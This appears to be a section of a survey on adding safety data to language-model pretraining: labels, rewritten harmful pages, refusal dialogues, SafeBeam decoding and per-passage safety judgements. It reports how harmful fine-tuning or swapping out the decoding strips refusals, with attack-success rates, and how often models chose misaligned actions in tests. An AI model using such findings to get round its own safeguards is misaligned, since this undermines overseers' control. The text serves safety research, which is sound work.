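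In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) wrote their labels in plain English. Their best method put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before many harmless passages and a matching sentence before most toxic ones. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, it lowered the probability of toxic output by 61% on average across four models, compared with 17% for filtering. Most of that improvement came from also putting the non-toxic label in the prompt. Without the label, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, or only about 7%, which left the model almost as toxic as one trained in the ordinary way.

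The labelled models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting offensive text. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at this task.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined several of these ideas in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used language models and a smaller classifier to score web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethical issues.

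One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, describes the positions of the three Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism, and that everyone deserves kindness. The excerpt of this version in the paper leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade, although rewriting is meant to preserve such facts.

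The researchers gave all the models similar post-training, including examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often attacks succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
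| Harm labels added, with guided decoding | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues think its training data had too little unsafe material for it to learn how to respond to such material. This fits the 4chan experiment, where some toxic data made later safety training more effective.

Refusals lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although the paper describes moral education as the largest gain. The order of the additions may have affected these figures, because the researchers tested each one only on top of the earlier ones. The drop from moral education might be due as much to the larger amount of safety text as to its ethical content.

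Refusal dialogues move refusal training into pretraining. They give the model far more examples of refusals, in conversations between many kinds of speaker, but do not remove its knowledge of what it refuses to do.

### Guided decoding

For the last step in the table, Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random places in unsafe passages. The token made up 5% of the passages' length and never appeared in safe text, so the model learned to predict it near harmful material.

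The researchers used that expectation to choose the model's words. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Their version, SafeBeam, first discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the warning token, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the warning token has a probability of 0.30, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.01 after each. SafeBeam discards the candidates with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, even though the first was the most probable, and prefers the one with 0.3.

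SafeBeam is close to an output filter that uses the model's own predictions, and anyone who runs the model can replace it with ordinary decoding. It also ranks candidates only against one another, so it keeps two of the four even if all of them are harmful.

Maini and colleagues compared adding labels during pretraining with adding them only during fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, attack success was about 8% with labels in pretraining and about 30% with labels only in fine-tuning. They conclude that the model must learn the labels early. But the model with late labels had gone through standard pretraining, while the 8% matches the result for the full method, which also includes rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those additions had already reduced attack success to 20% without labels, so they may account for much of the 22-point gap. They also do not say which decoding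 method produced the two figures. A fairer test would use the same rewritten data and decoding method for both models and vary only the stage at which labels are added.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports the two kinds of decoding separately. The researchers trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe text only and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and labels at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

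With ordinary sampling, the safest base models began with safe text and received the other material after 20% or 60% of training. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe. With SafeBeam, adding the other material from the start of training worked best. Both results held after fine-tuning on mathematics, except that with ordinary sampling, adding the material at 60% no longer worked as well as adding it at 20%.

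Labels may work better when introduced early because SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the warning token. Probes support this explanation because they separated harmful from harmless text best in models that had labels from the beginning, while without labels the starting time made only a slight difference. The best labelled models therefore represented harmful content more distinctly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training had removed it.

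Introducing safety text earlier also increases the total amount of it. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with that amount, so quantity alone cannot explain their results.

### Harsher tests of the same models

Training on mathematics problems shows only whether refusals survive an ordinary change to a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusals survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, using two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had released, one trained on standard data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text.

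Researchers fine-tuned the filtered model and the standard model on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested both on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

O'Brien and colleagues do not mention rewritten text or guided decoding, so it is unclear how far their result applies to the full method. If their filtered model was the one trained only on the safest text, the result agrees with the table above, where that model did worst. If the model was also trained on the rewritten text and refusals, these gave it little protection against harmful fine-tuning. Failing this test is also weak evidence that harmful associations were suppressed rather than removed, because the harmful examples used in fine-tuning can teach a model to comply.

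A later test did include the decoding method, SafeBeam. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned the released safety-pretrained model on harmful requests and answers. Attack success rose above 75%, as it did for an ordinary model with standard safety training. With SafeBeam, it still exceeded 60%. Together, the tests suggest that rewritten text and early refusals make a model less likely to lose its safety by accident but protect much less against someone who tries to remove it.

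The small size of these models also limits the conclusions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has little detailed knowledge, so its attack success rate mostly measures how often it attempts an answer. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost their safety training faster at first. The models in these experiments are too small to show whether methods that move safety into pretraining would counter this effect or suffer from it.

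### Harmful answers from harmless text

Li and colleagues argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour even if every training document is safe. To test this, they invented a medical world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause good or bad outcomes. A document might state that drug B leads to heart failure, which a patient needs to know. The only forbidden content starts with a harmful outcome and names a drug that would cause it.

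The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data, taught them to refuse forbidden questions, and then tried to undo the refusals. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that the models answered.

| Training data | When the start of a reply was supplied | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
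| Forbidden statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful outcomes deleted | near 0% | near 0% |
| Forbidden statements deleted, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deleting only the forbidden statements failed because the permitted statements gave the same facts in the opposite direction. A model that has learned that drug B causes heart failure may be able to infer the answer when someone asks how to cause heart failure. Rewriting did worse, perhaps because a warning that drug B can cause heart failure still links the outcome to the drug.

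Deleting every mention of a harmful outcome did prevent the answers, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology without such a loss, probably because most subjects in their general tests do not depend on it. In the invented world, side effects and ordinary uses are closely connected. The rewriting used a fixed template, which is cruder than the method in *Safety Pretraining*, so the result does not show that varied explanations would also fail.

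### Regular safety judgements

Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in the last row of the table, inserts frequent safety judgements into the training text. Li and colleagues split documents into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. They then added a short note after each passage, labelling it safe or naming the kind of harm. They ended the document after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop writing as well as to recognise harm.

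A model that checks its text every hundred words can stop after a harmful opening, and it does not need a special decoding method. Ordinary refusals are shallower because they mostly affect the first few words of an answer. The regular checks also differ from the warning tokens in *Safety Pretraining*, which are placed randomly and can come before the text they warn about.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and used the same format in post-training. To test whether the pretraining mattered, they compared a model that had the judgements in both stages with one that had them only in post-training. The first model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the second. It also raised slightly more false alarms, as 94.9% of its warnings were correct, compared with 97.8% for the second.

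The model that had learned the habit only in post-training lost it sooner under harmful fine-tuning. This comparison is cleaner than the one between early and late labels in *Safety Pretraining*, because both models learned the same kind of judgement. The model that learned it in both stages also did better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but its lead in recognising harm shrank considerably as the models grew.

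### Safety text at the end of pretraining

Most of these studies examine how early safety training should begin. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the last text a model trains on before post-training also matters. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

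All six copies then had the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO training on general helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal DPO erased:

erosion = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO

Before DPO, the copy trained on safety text refused about as often as the copy trained on web pages. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 percentage points in the safety copy and by 32.2 in the web copy. When the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rate fell by 6.1 and 16.9 points, respectively. Auditors testing the two copies before this last stage would have judged them equally safe.

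The protection depended on what the text contained and when the model trained on it. Text about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, but it gave no consistent protection. In another test, two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusals on one benchmark fell by 2.6 points during DPO for the copy that trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7 points for the copy that trained on it first.

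This is consistent with the advantage of early labels that Sam and colleagues found. In their experiments, the labels and rewritten text continued until the end of pretraining no matter when they began, so every model that received them also ended pretraining on safety text.

The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of pretraining. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Keeping the share near 1% with 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. Lu and colleagues had 219 million tokens of unique safety text and repeated it to reach 500 million.

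The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. Another classifier's ratings of how harmful the outputs were differed at most weakly between the two copies. The safety text had done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than to improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues added text to change how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. Filtering out most discussion of AI had lowered their rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. For another model, they left the web text unfiltered and added machine-written news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems act well when facing high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1% of the training data, and the rate fell to 9%.

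The researchers based those documents on the test scenarios, so the 9% partly reflects practice on similar cases. They also used 1,503 textbook questions for which they had written no matching documents. The rate on these fell from 40% to 6%, which is better evidence that the behaviour generalised.

Documents about badly behaved AI had less effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the standard model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiment.

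The benefit of the good examples also lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Adding the documents early made little difference. Without that prompt, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the documents appeared only in the last 1% of base model training, and 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

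The documents lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models were too small for realistic tests in which an AI system has tools and a long task, so the results show what a model predicts an assistant would choose more than what it would do in practice.

### Whether the association is gone

Most of these methods cannot remove a harmful association because they depend on it. A model has to detect toxic text to predict a bad label or a verdict of "unsafe". Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples to unfiltered data worked about as well as adding them to filtered data. Negative portrayals of AI remained in the unfiltered data, but the new documents trained the model to predict different behaviour from an assistant.

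Rewriting a document can remove details just as filtering it out would. For example, a page of weapons instructions rewritten as an article on why such weapons are dangerous no longer teaches the method. But a fuller rewrite preserves more of the original knowledge, and *Safety Pretraining* aimed to preserve as much as possible.

Under the theory proposed by Ji and colleagues, including safety text in pretraining could make safety training last longer because it lowers the ratio of pretraining data to safety data. If post-training uses 100 million tokens of safety data after 600 billion tokens of pretraining, the ratio is 6,000. If 100 billion of those pretraining tokens are safety text, the ratio is about 5. The model's refusals would then be much harder to undo, even if it still encoded every harmful association it had learned from the other 500 billion tokens.

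Maini and colleagues argue that alignment after pretraining is not unlearning, but their results do not show unlearning either, because they measured how well refusals survived rather than a relearning ratio.

The closest evidence comes from tests by Li and colleagues of the model with regular safety judgements. In the main tests, the company offering fine-tuning controlled the process. It mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety judgement. Attack success was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers removed both measures, as anyone with the weights could, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%.
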